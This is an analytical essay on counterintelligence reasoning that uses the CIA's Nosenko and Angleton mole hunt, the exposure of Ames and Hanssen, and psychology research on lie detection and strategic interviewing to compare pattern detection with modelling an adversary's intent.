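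Nosenko seemed to fit a KGB plan to mislead the CIA. He said KGB surveillance in Moscow had exposed two of the CIA's most important Soviet agents, Pyotr Popov and Oleg Penkovsky. Bagley concluded that this account could not be right, and that a mole had betrayed Popov. If so, Nosenko was leading the CIA away from the mole.

Bagley defended this view for the rest of his life, including in his *Prepared Testimony* (1978) to a congressional committee and in a memoir, *Spy Wars* (2007). His best argument is that the CIA did have moles. In a statement printed in *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* (2014), the proceedings of a conference on Angleton, he counts at least two during Angleton's time and sees circumstantial evidence of two more. One, whom the KGB codenamed Dobble, exposed twelve people secretly helping the CIA, and the Soviets shot some of them. Bagley adds that each of the CIA's mole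 hunts followed a specific lead, such as Golitsyn's report of a spy codenamed Sasha whose real name began with K.

Some people with knowledge of Soviet intelligence find Bagley persuasive. Gordievsky, who spied for Britain while serving in the KGB, and Volodarsky reviewed his book sympathetically in *The Spectator* and called him the greatest expert on the case. At the Angleton conference, Carl Colby, whose father had dismissed Angleton while serving as director of the CIA, attributed the suspicions to the psychological effect of Angleton's betrayal by Philby, with whom he used to have long lunches. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the suspicions were correct.

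Heuer thinks it would have been irresponsible not to consider the master plot seriously, given what the CIA knew at the time. He came to believe in it himself in 1965, when he first heard the argument from motive. He had been the headquarters desk officer for Goleniewski's case, so he had seen how much damage one well-placed spy could do.

But a motive is weak evidence that a particular person is a fake. The KGB would have wanted to deceive the CIA whether or not Nosenko was part of the attempt, so its motive hardly changes the odds that he was. Finding a mole wouldn't settle the question either, since the KGB could have had a spy in the CIA and lost a genuine defector in the same year. A guardian can use motive to decide what to investigate, and Bagley's precedents were reason enough to investigate Nosenko, but they didn't justify concluding that he was a fake.

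### Why each supporter became a suspect

In a litmus test, an officer compares a doubtful source with a trusted one and looks for contradictions. This can expose a false source quickly if the trusted one is right. Believers in the master plot trusted Golitsyn, who had warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. When Nosenko contradicted Golitsyn, they took it as a sign that Nosenko was false. Anyone who later supported Nosenko also became a suspect, because supporting him meant contradicting Golitsyn.

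Heuer points out that the most knowledgeable of the later sources would have failed this test. They reported that Nosenko's defection had genuinely distressed the KGB, and that the KGB was unwilling to use one of its own staff officers as a false defector. They also knew nothing of a huge deception programme or a mole at the level Angleton feared.

An officer can reasonably become more suspicious of a source who vouches for a suspected plant. Suppose he is 90% sure that Nosenko is a plant and thinks one new source in five is under KGB control. Honest sources tell the truth about Nosenko, while controlled ones always say he is genuine. If a new source says Nosenko is genuine, the officer should raise his probability that the source is controlled from 20% to 71%. He should also become less sure that Nosenko is a plant, and after three such sources he should have largely given up that suspicion.

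The result is very different if he believes in a master plot. He then thinks that if Nosenko is a plant, nine in ten of the other sources are probably controlled as well.

| Sources who say Nosenko is genuine | Probability he is a plant, if one source in five is controlled | Probability he is a plant, if a plot controls nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| One | 64% | 89% |
| Two | 26% | 88% |
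| Three | 7% | 87% |

The believer expects to hear that Nosenko is genuine almost as often if there is a plot as if there isn't, so hearing it gives him very little evidence either way. His arithmetic is correct. If he made a mistake, it was assuming too confidently that the sources were connected.

Angleton also treated Nosenko's supposed guilt as evidence for the theory that had made Nosenko look guilty. Cleveland Cram, a CIA officer who studied Angleton's career, writes in a 1992 draft published by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, that Angleton later kept returning to the case to support his belief in a campaign of Soviet deception. Cram adds that some of Angleton's supporters in universities and think tanks spread the idea. If the theory is a reason to doubt Nosenko, those doubts can't also count as independent support for the theory.

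### 835 pages of discrepancies

Bagley also had evidence from Nosenko's own story. He listed hundreds of discrepancies in a report that colleagues called the Thousand Pager (835 pages according to Heuer, 885 according to The Washington Times). Some were lies, such as Nosenko's claim to be a lieutenant colonel when he was a captain. He had also invented a telegram ordering him back to Moscow, which persuaded the CIA to take him at once. Bagley further argued that Nosenko could not have reviewed the Oswald file or been the person he first claimed to be.

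This evidence failed to correct the mistakes of people who had become attached to a theory of the KGB's plans. Three reviewers narrowed the hundreds of discrepancies to 14 that mattered, and even then they split two to one in Nosenko's favour.

A long list of discrepancies can be misleading because its length depends on the amount of questioning. A genuine defector who made 10,000 checkable statements and got 97% of them right would leave 300 discrepancies. Hostile interrogators looking for contradictions would find more. The number means little without an estimate of how many discrepancies a genuine KGB officer would have produced in the same conditions, allowing for his fear, his vanity and his interrogators' mistakes.

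Heuer concluded that the discrepancies all had explanations other than KGB control. Translators had been sloppy and interviewers had asked too few follow-up questions. Nosenko had an unusual background and personality, and some of the strange events in his story were coincidences. The CIA's treatment of him had caused other problems. Nosenko's lie about his rank, told to impress his hosts, made him an unreliable witness, but he may still have been a genuine defector.

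The same discrepancy can support either side, depending on what an analyst assumes. Gordon Stewart, who reviewed the case for the CIA, criticised Bagley's analysis for assuming guilt and then reading each discrepancy as proof of it. Solie thought the value of Nosenko's information created a presumption in Nosenko's favour, so he looked for plausible explanations of the anomalies and accepted that some might never be explained. His starting point is better than Bagley's only if the information was valuable.

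Bagley had his own complaints about how the agency used his work. He said that after he left for a post abroad, his division condensed the file to about 440 pages and turned separate doubts into sweeping conclusions. One was that Nosenko had never served in the KGB section that worked against the American embassy. Bagley thought the doubts were justified but the conclusions debatable and unnecessary. His objection is reasonable because an analyst can notice that part of a story is false without knowing what happened instead. Combining many small doubts into a new life story for Nosenko gave his defenders something easier to refute.

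### What a plot would have cost

In cost accounting, an officer asks whether the enemy would lose more from a deception than he could gain. Solie's interviews suited this approach because he tried to learn everything Nosenko knew instead of trying to catch him lying. The FBI reported that the interviews led to at least nine new counterintelligence cases.

In all, Nosenko identified or gave leads to 238 Americans and about 200 other foreigners in whom the KGB had taken some interest. He also provided information on about 2,000 KGB staff officers. Golitsyn had already reported in general terms that the KGB was bugging the American embassy in Moscow. Nosenko said which offices had microphones and where the microphones were, so the State Department agreed to tear out the walls. It found 52 microphones, 47 of them still active.

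Bagley argued that the KGB could reveal the microphones without losing much because Golitsyn had already mentioned the bugging. Heuer writes that Nosenko's accusers generally gave him no credit for reporting an operation if an earlier defector had reported it, because the KGB already knew that the Americans had heard of it. If nobody had reported it, they doubted his account because they couldn't confirm it. Under those rules, almost nothing he told them could count in his favour.

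Some accusers also understated what Nosenko had provided. A CIA memo of March 1964 called his production of intelligence "practically nil" and gave this as a reason to doubt him. According to another internal memo, published by The Black Vault, that assessment was wrong, and nobody had consulted the only three people in the agency's clandestine service who had the background to make it.

Weighing what the enemy lost through a source's information can help to clear him, but it can't show that he is false, because a genuine defector may not know anything important. This test also depends on knowing what the enemy is willing to lose. Deception is most likely when the enemy has an aim important enough to justify almost any sacrifice. An analyst who assumes that the enemy will accept only ordinary losses may therefore be right in most cases but wrong in the most important one.

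This objection becomes less convincing as the supposed sacrifices increase. If the master plot existed, the KGB was giving away not only Nosenko's information but everything from the other sources it supposedly controlled. A former counterintelligence chief in the CIA's Soviet division told Heuer that he began to doubt the theory when he learned that a senior East European officer had been supplying important military documents from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact for years. Sacrificing military secrets on this scale to protect a mole was harder to believe than sacrificing some spies. The most committed believers concluded instead that the mole must be even more important than they had thought.

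Weighing what the KGB would have to sacrifice is a form of intent modelling, since it requires an estimate of what the KGB valued. The Nosenko case therefore doesn't show that a guardian should ignore the deceiver's aims. But Solie's successful approach required much shallower reasoning about others' thinking than the master plot theory did, because he only had to judge whether the KGB would sacrifice so much, not what it expected Angleton to conclude from the sacrifice.

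### Predictions that nobody wrote down

Heuer's remaining approach is to treat the suspected deception as a hypothesis and write down in advance what should happen if it is correct. This makes a failed prediction harder to explain away. Nobody did this explicitly with Nosenko, but the master plot theory implied several predictions.

The theory implied that Nosenko might confess, because his interrogators had total control over him and thought they knew the purpose of his mission. He admitted only a few self-serving lies. The CIA had similar advantages when it interrogated Yuri Loginov, another suspected Soviet plant, in South Africa, and that interrogation failed too. The theory also implied that investigators should find the mole, because only a limited number of CIA officers could have been guiding the operation. They searched extensively and didn't find one. Finally, Nosenko's leads should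 have pointed to agents who were no longer useful to the KGB, or to nobody at all. Some did, but a significant number pointed to valuable agents.

Together, these failures should have worried a believer, though none was decisive on its own. A trained plant might hold out, and a good mole might escape an investigation, as Bagley believed several had. Suppose each of the three predictions had a 50% chance of failing even if the theory was true, and was certain to fail if it was false. If the failures were independent, an officer who started out 90% sure of the theory should have ended up about 53% sure.

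Predictions are useful only if the case is still producing events that could prove the theory wrong within a reasonable time. Analysts must also say what would change their minds, which Heuer thinks few of them are comfortable doing. His own doubts began when his expectations failed one after another. Those who regarded the plot as an established fact could find reasons to ignore the same failures.

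### When a simulated player reasons too deeply

Reasoning too deeply can lead to mistakes even without Angleton's personality or career. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024), Alon, Schulz and colleagues give the example of a friend who doesn't wave back at you in the street. Perhaps he didn't see you. If you assume he was thinking about you, you may conclude he saw you and ignored you. With another layer of reasoning, you may decide he followed you there to upset you.

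They tested this kind of mistake in the ultimatum game in which a level 1 sender had fooled a level 0 receiver by posing as random. This time they included a level 2 receiver, which expects a sender to be either a level 1 deceiver or truly random. Its extra depth helped against the real deceiver, because it recognised the disguise and pretended to be harder to please than it was to get better offers.

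The level 2 receiver did worse against simpler opponents. It took an average of five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for the level 0 receiver, because random offers might have been part of a trick. It also mistook the ordinary greedy sender for a random one, because the greedy sender opened by offering nothing, which a level 1 deceiver would not have done. The receiver therefore accepted most of its offers. Since the receiver rarely refused, the greedy sender had no reason to raise its offers, and the receiver never saw the evidence that would have corrected its mistake.

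The receiver was slow to trust the random sender, but it became passive with the greedy one rather than hostile, so "paranoia" doesn't quite describe its behaviour. The closest resemblance to the Nosenko case is that a wrong theory can cut off the evidence against it. The CIA's hostile interrogators were looking for contradictions, and much of the information that later helped clear Nosenko emerged only when Solie questioned him differently.

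Alon and colleagues also made the players' choices much noisier, so a sender's offers matched its aims less closely. The level 2 receiver then stopped treating random behaviour as a deliberate disguise and instead concluded that the sender was carrying out its policy badly. In this model, therefore, a receiver becomes suspicious only when behaviour is ambiguous and the receiver believes it is intentional. The discrepancies Bagley found were also ambiguous, and an officer who expected bad translations and careless questioning would have had less reason to see a plan in them.

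The simulated receiver's design prevents it from considering that a greedy sender might not be thinking about it at all, whereas CIA officers could consider that Nosenko was genuine, and many did. Alon and colleagues suggest letting a player assign probabilities to opponents at several levels, although this would take more computation. The player could also reduce its depth of reasoning once it learns that its partner isn't trying to deceive it.

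Heuer recommends something similar for an intelligence service. He argues that once serious doubts arose about Bagley's analysis, the division should have told one officer to assume Nosenko was innocent and see how well the evidence fitted. In 1981 Heuer had wanted a staff to argue for deception, and the Nosenko case shows why such a staff would need someone to argue the other side.

### The cost of suspicion and the cost of trust

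The CIA's mistake most obviously harmed Nosenko, but the search for a mole also harmed the agency's own officers. The agency later decided that it had unfairly held back the careers of three officers it had investigated. Bagley replied that outsiders didn't know what evidence had led to the investigations, and that ignoring such leads would have been negligent. Even if he was right, the three officers could still have been innocent. If the KGB has one mole among hundreds of officers who fit a vague description, nearly everyone the agency investigates will be loyal.

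The effect on operations against the Soviet Union is harder to establish. Critics say Angleton's suspicions paralysed them and led the CIA to turn away genuine volunteers. Bagley called the paralysis "pure invention" and said the agency rejected no would-be defectors in Angleton's time. But he conceded that Angleton sometimes made his colleagues' jobs harder by keeping so much information to himself. The CIA's internal study of what it calls the "monster plot" doesn't resolve the disagreement, because its investigators lacked the time to examine the effect on other Soviet operations in depth and the people they spoke to had differing views. An agency that thinks the enemy controls its sources will presumably use them less, but nobody has measured how much the CIA lost.

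The preface to the CIA's study also cautions that a later investigation can't fully recover how events looked to the people involved. That is a fair defence of the officers who first suspected Nosenko, but a weaker defence of keeping him locked up as the evidence in his favour accumulated.

As in the Abwehr, officers' careers became tied to their positions on Nosenko. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, an obituary in *Studies in Intelligence*, Heuer feared in 1975 that his position would keep him from advancing further in operations. Bagley complained that the team that reviewed the case in 1976 never interviewed the counterintelligence analysts who had worked on it for nine years. He also said that senior officials warned a colleague who still doubted Nosenko to drop the matter. If Bagley was right, the agency had replaced one conclusion that officers could not safely question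 with another.

The reaction against Angleton may have made it harder to find real spies. Bagley said that critics dismissed suspicion as "sick-think", and that CIA officers became reluctant to examine their doubts for fear colleagues would call them paranoid. He thought this lasted until the mid-1980s, when the Soviets arrested all the CIA's sources in Soviet intelligence. He also blamed the new readiness to trust sources for the CIA's failure to notice that its agents in Cuba were under Cuban control.

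Bagley had an obvious interest in this explanation, but he wasn't alone in offering it. A later editor of Heuer's article remarked that Nosenko's exoneration had contributed to the CIA's reluctance to suspect Aldrich Ames, an officer who was selling its secrets to the KGB. How much it contributed is uncertain, because people are often slow to suspect a colleague even when they haven't recently been embarrassed by a false suspicion.

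## What exposed the moles Ames and Hanssen

Aldrich Ames, whom the CIA was slow to suspect, had the job of checking whether the agency's Soviet agents were genuine. On 16 April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and left an envelope for the senior KGB officer there. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), the envelope contained a description of two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA and a request for $50,000. Ames got the money on 17 May. On 13 June, without prompting, he handed over documents identifying more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's best Soviet sources. He later admitted he did this partly to protect himself, because KGB officers working for the Americans were best placed to report him.

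FBI agents arrested Ames in February 1994, almost nine years after he began spying. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked mostly on Soviet counterintelligence, evaded capture even longer, spying in three separate periods between 1979 and 2001. Investigators identified Ames through his bank records and Hanssen through a Russian source.

### Thirty failures and three explanations

In the autumn of 1985 the CIA began to learn that the Soviets were arresting its agents. In August a KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, had given information that led the CIA to Edward Lee Howard, a former employee who was selling secrets to the KGB. Howard explained some of the losses, but by the end of the year it was clear that he had never known about some of the lost agents. By the autumn of 1986 as many as 30 CIA and FBI operations had failed or run into trouble. In January 1987 the head of the CIA's Soviet counterintelligence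 group wrote that he knew of no remaining Soviet case that was producing anything worthwhile.

This anomaly was obvious without a statistical test, but the CIA still had to find its cause. It considered three explanations: each case might have failed through its own flaws, the KGB might have broken into the agency's communications or its Moscow office, or there might be a mole. A senior official reviewed the cases one at a time and found problems in each that could account for its failure. But most intelligence operations, including successful ones, probably had such problems, and they didn't explain why so many cases had failed within months of each other.

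The CIA's reasoning about the KGB also led it away from suspecting a mole. Its specialists believed that a service with a spy inside the agency would never arrest everyone he had named at once, since that would draw attention to him. Ames's KGB handlers apparently agreed. He said they told him they regretted putting him in danger, but their political leaders felt they had little choice. The CIA had understood how KGB officers thought but failed to consider that their superiors might overrule them. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), the FBI's experts had reached the opposite conclusion by 1988. They thought such quick and decisive arrests showed that the Soviets had detailed information from a well-placed mole.

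The KGB tried to encourage the wrong explanations. It spread word among its own staff that Howard was to blame. It gave false accounts of the arrests to sources it knew were working for the CIA, then arrested those sources too. It had one prisoner contact somebody in the United States as though he were still free. In June 1988 a KGB officer gave the CIA information suggesting that five of the cases had failed because of sloppy work by the agents or their American handlers. CIA officers disagreed about whether to believe him and spent much of the next two years analysing what he had said.

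By late 1986, investigators suspected that these stories might be part of a pattern. But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no sign that recognising a ploy brought them any closer to suspecting that the KGB was protecting a mole. This is the best evidence in the Ames case for intent modelling, because the investigators had detected a deception but failed to work out its purpose. If the agents had simply been careless, the KGB would have had little reason to work so hard to say so. But the KGB would also have wanted to protect a successful break-in to the CIA's communications, so asking about its motive would have eliminated only one of the three explanations.

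### A search without suspects

The CIA's first team to investigate the losses, formed in October 1986, had four members, two of them retired officers working on contract. They looked for what the failed cases had in common, but they didn't draw up a list of suspects or systematically compare the failures with the cases that survived. They then spent months on Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the Moscow embassy, after another guard claimed that Lonetree had let the KGB into the building. The claim turned out to be false. Ames, by then working in Rome, wrote to the KGB in September 1987 that the Lonetree affair would divert attention from him.

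The FBI had lost two important sources of its own and set up a separate team. When the team found that as many as 250 employees in the Washington field office alone had probably known about the sources, it gave up on examining those employees for signs such as sudden wealth. In its September 1987 report, the team said it had found no evidence of a current spy in the FBI, though Hanssen had by then been working for the KGB for two years. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General points out that the report didn't mention that the team had hardly looked.

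The CIA Inspector General's 1994 account of the Ames investigation attributes some of this neglect to James Angleton, whose excesses had left counterintelligence with little standing in the agency. The search was weakest between 1988 and 1990, when the officers involved were mostly doing other work.

### The warnings about Ames

In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames seemed to have become rich. ABC News' *The Assets* (2013), which draws on a memoir by two of the investigators, names her as Diana Worthen, a friend of Ames and his wife Rosario from their time in Mexico City. Rosario had told her they had paid the full asking price of $540,000 for a house, in cash. Worthen's tip was much better than a general report of high spending because she knew that Ames had been short of money before he went to Rome, that Rosario's family wasn't wealthy, and that Ames would have known about the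 lost agents.

The investigator who received the case confirmed that there was no record of a mortgage. The Treasury Department also found three large transactions: cash deposits of $13,000 in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986, and an exchange of Italian lire for $22,107 in 1989. The investigator then went on a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he came back, his superiors sent him abroad to follow other leads.

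He also had reason to be cautious about treating wealth as a sign of spying. He had recently spent a year investigating another employee who had access to some of the lost cases, did badly on polygraph tests and spent far more than the job paid. The money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance. Ames told colleagues much the same story about his wife, and he had a notarised letter ready to show that the house was a gift from his mother-in-law.

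Most of the warnings about Ames had an innocent explanation that somebody was willing to accept.

| Warning | Why it led nowhere |
|---|---|
| In 1986 a polygraph suggested deception about whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him | Ames said that his work made him think about such approaches, and that he was worried about one in Rome |
| Colleagues in Rome talked about his lavish spending | They believed that his wife's family was rich |
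| He bought a Jaguar worth about $49,000 | He had borrowed $25,000 of the price from a credit union |
| In 1991 a colleague said he wouldn't be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy | The colleague withdrew the remark, and a security officer saw nothing in the background check that bore on espionage |
| In April 1991 a polygraph suggested deception about foreign contacts | A different examiner tested him again four days later, and he passed |
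| Investigators still couldn't account for his money | An officer in Bogotá reported in July 1991, on very limited information, that his in-laws were prominent and financially stable |

Each of these explanations was plausible, but investigators seldom considered the warnings together. The examiners who gave Ames his 1991 polygraph didn't have the results of the background check and asked only the routine questions about money. One wrote in his notes that he wasn't completely convinced "because of the money situation". Yet Ames passed, as he had once before while spying, and the result made the investigators less suspicious. That autumn they put the inquiry into him on hold.

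Ames didn't need any special skill to pass his polygraph tests. He said the KGB never trained him to beat them and only advised him to relax. Several examiners later told the CIA's inspector general that the colleagues who tested Ames had been too friendly, and that he therefore hadn't been afraid enough for the test to work.

### The match of August 1992

The CIA and FBI began a proper joint search in 1991, with two officers from each agency. By August they had a list of 198 CIA employees who had known about the lost cases, and they chose 29 for closer attention. Members of the team conceded that this selection relied more on judgment than on method. The CIA officers included some people because of "vibes", while the FBI officers, who mostly didn't know the suspects, went largely by access. Ames was on everyone's list, but some members were more suspicious of other people.

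Ames was the only one of the 29 whose finances the team investigated, because he was the only one with unexplained wealth on record. In the spring of 1992 the team's superiors told the investigator, Dan Payne, to finish the work he had begun in 1989, and the CIA asked banks and credit card companies for Ames's records. The records showed that Ames and his wife were charging up to $30,000 a month.

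Meanwhile Sandy Grimes, a CIA officer on the team, was compiling a chronology of Ames's activities. Some of the material came from his cover story. In 1985 he had permission to meet Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat specialising in arms control, supposedly to judge whether the CIA could recruit him. But Chuvakhin was carrying Ames's documents to the KGB and bringing back cash, usually between $20,000 and $50,000 at a time. Ames soon stopped filing reports on their lunches, but the FBI's Washington field office had its own records of them. The FBI eventually identified more than 14 meetings between May 1985 and July 1986.

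In August 1992 Grimes compared the dates of the meetings and the deposits. She found that large deposits had followed three of the meetings, according to ABC News. Ames usually made the deposits on the next business day, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many large deposits Ames made in total. If there were 14 meetings in the period's roughly 300 working days, a deposit on a random working day had about a 5% chance of falling on the day after a meeting. If Ames made only three large deposits, the chance that all three would follow meetings by luck was about 1 in 10,000. If he made ten, the chance that at least three would do so was about 1 in 100.

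The value of the match as evidence also depends on how many people might have been the mole. About 40 CIA employees had known about nearly all the lost cases. Suppose each was equally likely to be the mole, the mole was certain to produce such a match, and an innocent employee had a 1 in 100 chance of producing one by coincidence. The match then raises the probability that Ames was guilty from 2.5% to about 72%. If he had been a random member of a workforce of 10,000 with one mole, the same match would have raised it only to about 1%. The list of people with access was therefore as important as the bank records in identifying Ames.

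Rich in-laws or emerald smuggling from Colombia could explain Ames's wealth, but not why he kept depositing money the day after having lunch with a Soviet diplomat.

This was pattern detection, but the team had to know which pattern to look for. Its members already thought there might be a mole, so they had a reason to draw up the list and ask for the bank records. They also had a simple theory that a paid spy receives cash when he hands over documents and has to put it somewhere. Without that theory, they could have compared the deposits with Ames's holidays, his office moves or hundreds of other things, and some would have matched by luck. Like the analyst in the example with 100 indicators, they used their theory to choose which indicator to watch. This required almost no depth of mentalising, since they didn't have to consider what the KGB expected the CIA to think.

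Concentrating on Ames was risky because the team compiled a detailed chronology only for him and would have had little to fall back on if he had been innocent. But unlike the master plot theory about Nosenko, the case against Ames could easily have failed a test, the comparison of the chronology with the bank records.

Investigators eventually found that Ames had $1,326,310 in income that neither his salary nor any other known source could explain, but this didn't prove he was a spy. The FBI opened an intensive investigation in 1993, and officials became certain only that September, when agents found a note to the Russians in his rubbish.

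Investigators could have matched Ames's bank records to the records of his meetings much earlier. Both were available by 1987 and 1988, but nobody compared them until 1992. The CIA Inspector General calls Ames a careless spy and estimates that the failure to put enough people on his finances delayed his identification by at least two years.

### The wrong suspect at the wrong agency

After Ames's arrest, the FBI kept looking for another mole. It decided early on that he worked at the CIA and spent a long time investigating a CIA employee. According to *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the bureau had focused from the outset on "the wrong suspect at the wrong agency".

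Like the receiver in Alon and colleagues' ultimatum game, the FBI hadn't included the right answer among the possibilities it considered, and investigating CIA officers more thoroughly couldn't reveal a spy who worked for the FBI. The mistake doesn't seem to have been a lack of strategic depth, since simply listing everyone with access at both agencies would have avoided it. Anderson (2003), in *Probe faults FBI for failing to catch spy Robert Hanssen*, reports the inspector general's finding that the bureau had an almost blind trust in its own agents. A presidential advisory board had criticised the CIA for a similar attitude in 1986, after Howard's defection.

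The financial pattern that exposed Ames would have been harder to see in Hanssen, because he didn't spend his money conspicuously. Colleagues knew him as a devout Catholic with six children and strongly anti-Communist views. He had no problems with alcohol, drugs or gambling. An investigator who expected the mole to resemble Ames would have passed over him.

But Hanssen did leave traces. He discussed secret sources with people who had no reason to know about them. He broke into colleagues' computers, then reported it himself as a demonstration of poor security, and nobody questioned this. Later, while working at the State Department, he tried to install a password-breaking program and said he wanted to connect a colour printer. He also regularly searched the FBI's case files for his own name and address to find out whether he was under investigation. The computer system could log these searches,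 but the FBI reviewed the logs only after someone had made an allegation.

The FBI finally identified Hanssen through information it received from a Russian source in late 2000. The bureau then offered him a senior post at headquarters so that it could watch him closely. The investigation took three months. According to the FBI, agents arrested him in February 2001 at a park in Vienna, Virginia, as he was leaving a package of classified documents for the Russians.

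### Checks that nobody made

Both cases lend some support to those who favour rules and random checks. In the late 1970s the CIA began randomly searching people as they left its buildings, but it soon stopped because the searches were inconvenient. Ames knew they had stopped when he carried five to seven pounds of secret messages out of headquarters in plastic bags in June 1985. If guards had searched one person in ten at random, someone who carried out a bag of documents on 14 occasions would have had a 77% chance of being searched at least once. Ames might have responded by taking fewer documents or hiding them better, but that would also have reduced the damage.

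Ames said that he might not have become a spy if he had known that he would face a polygraph the following year. He hadn't taken one for almost ten years. A convicted man's account of his own motives deserves some scepticism, but this one fits what the theory of inspection games would predict. Passing the polygraph in 1986 had the opposite effect, because it gave him confidence.

The FBI checked Hanssen even less. In 25 years it never gave him a polygraph or asked him for a financial disclosure form, and it repeated his background investigation only once. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals* says a commission on the case found the bureau had violated a presidential order requiring financial disclosures. A routine review of computer searches might have been more useful than these checks. Even with no theory of who the mole was, reviewers could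 have flagged employees who searched espionage files for their own names, although some would presumably have been innocent and just curious.

### Sources on the other side

A source in the enemy's service may have seen the mole's name or the documents he supplied, in which case investigators don't have to infer his guilt from his behaviour. Ames evidently thought such sources were the greatest danger to him, since he betrayed the ones who might have exposed him. Yurchenko's information about Howard shows how quickly a source like this can lead investigators to a spy.

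Guardians can't get these sources whenever they need them. In 1987 the CIA and FBI began trying to recruit Soviet intelligence officers who might know about the lost agents, and were prepared to pay a high price. By Ames's arrest in 1994, the effort had produced only marginal results. Luck therefore played a part in Hanssen's exposure, though perhaps not a very large one, because the agencies were still looking for moles. Freeh credits the case to the search they had kept up since Ames, in *Statement of FBI Director Louis J. Freeh*.

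Sources can also be wrong. In August 1990 a defector told the CIA that the KGB had recruited a CIA officer in the 1970s, a man known for carousing and expensive tastes. Investigators spent more than a year on this lead before they judged it unreliable. In October 1991 a CIA officer abroad reported that the KGB had a Soviet-born spy in the agency, but he had probably invented the story to help his career or make money. The KGB officer who in 1988 blamed the losses on careless work was delivering disinformation. A guardian who relies on sources must still decide which to believe, as the CIA had to do with Nosenko. A source is more helpful if it gives investigators something they can check, such as a name, because they can then watch that person.

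In both cases, getting the right information mattered more than analysing behaviour or the KGB's plans in greater depth. The CIA's bank inquiries did more to identify Ames in a few months than years of studying how the lost operations had gone wrong. In the Hanssen case, the FBI kept investigating the wrong agency until it got information from outside. But information alone was not enough in the Ames case, because the decisive records had been available for years before anybody had a reason to compare them.

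Two famous cases can't show how moles are usually exposed. Adding two more from the same period makes sources look more important, because Goleniewski's information exposed Felfe in West Germany and Yurchenko's exposed Howard, leaving Ames as the exception among the four. But all four were damaging spies whose exposure became public. A clerk whom a guard catches with documents in his first week is unlikely to become famous, so a list of famous spies will understate what routine checks achieve. It also leaves out every mole who was never caught, including any who were not named by an enemy defector and kept their money out of the bank.

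## Do people catch lies by cues or by reading the liar's strategy?

Ames talked his way past polygraph examiners in 1986 and again in 1991. Experiments suggest that most people, including professionals, would also struggle to tell from an interview whether a man like him was lying. Psychologists have tried two ways to help people do better. One, which roughly matches pattern detection, is to have them look for a single reliable sign of lying. The other, which is closer to intent modelling, is to teach them to predict how a liar will handle their questions.

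### Slightly better than a coin toss

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 true and false statements without training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies. Because they also called 39% of the true statements lies, their accusation raises the odds that somebody is lying by only about a fifth.

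In 20 comparisons, people such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors were no better at detecting lies than people without their experience who judged the same statements. Across the whole literature, the experts were more suspicious, but once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies, they were hardly more accurate. These averages don't seem to hide a few talented individuals. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo later looked at individual scores and found that the best, at about 75%, were no higher than guessing could have produced.

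The results are poor partly because people look for the wrong things. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact, but the evidence doesn't support this. A bigger problem is that liars behave much like truth-tellers. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 88 behavioural cues in which the median difference between the two groups was a tenth of a standard deviation. If half the speakers are lying, somebody who used a cue of that strength perfectly would be right about 52% of the time.

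Knowing how a person normally behaves helps a little in catching their lies. Judges who had already seen the speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for judges who hadn't. This gives some support to looking for departures from normal behaviour.

### Asking about facts the suspect doesn't know you have

The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Maria Hartwig proposed in 2008 that interviewers should practise "instrumental mind-reading", which means trying to predict what a guilty or innocent person will do without working out everything the person is thinking. They mainly apply this idea through the strategic use of evidence, which *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005) describes in detail.

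Suppose a witness saw a suspect's car near the scene of a burglary. Many interviewers would begin by telling the suspect this. If he is guilty, he then knows what his story has to explain and can say he parked there to visit a shop.

An interviewer using the strategic approach keeps quiet about the witness and asks the suspect to describe his day. A guilty man will probably not mention the street where the burglary happened. She then asks whether he owns a car, what it looks like, whether he used it that day and where he drove. If he is guilty, he has to choose between placing himself near the crime and denying something she may be able to prove. An innocent man who parked in the street has less reason to hide it, and will probably mention it. She brings up the witness only after he has answered. If he said the car was at home all day, his statement contradicts the evidence.

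In an early test, Hartwig and her colleagues had some students steal money from a briefcase in a shop. Others handled the briefcase for an innocent reason, so the witness and fingerprint evidence fit both groups equally well. Other students then watched recordings of the interviews and judged who was lying. They were right just over 42% of the time when the interviewer revealed the evidence at the start, and just over 60% when she revealed it at the end.

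The fingerprints alone could not show who was guilty, because everyone had left them. The groups responded differently to questions about the briefcase because the thieves wanted to hide that they had touched it. The American message about Midway's water supply similarly drew out information that the other side would otherwise have kept hidden.

Hartwig and her colleagues then tested whether they could teach the method, in an experiment published in 2006. They gave half of 82 police trainees about three hours' training in how to find potentially incriminating facts in a case file, plan questions around them and hold the facts back. The training didn't cover body language or other signs of lying. Each trainee read a short file on a mock theft, interviewed one suspect and decided whether the suspect was lying. The untrained group could conduct their interviews however they liked.

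| Interviewers | Liars identified | Truth-tellers believed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 18 of 21 | 17 of 20 | 85.4% |
| Untrained | 11 of 20 | 12 of 21 | 56.1% |

*The counts follow from the percentages that Hartwig reports.*

The trained group caught more liars and made fewer false accusations, so they weren't just more suspicious. But with only 41 interviews in each group, the true accuracy of trained interviewers could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 93%.

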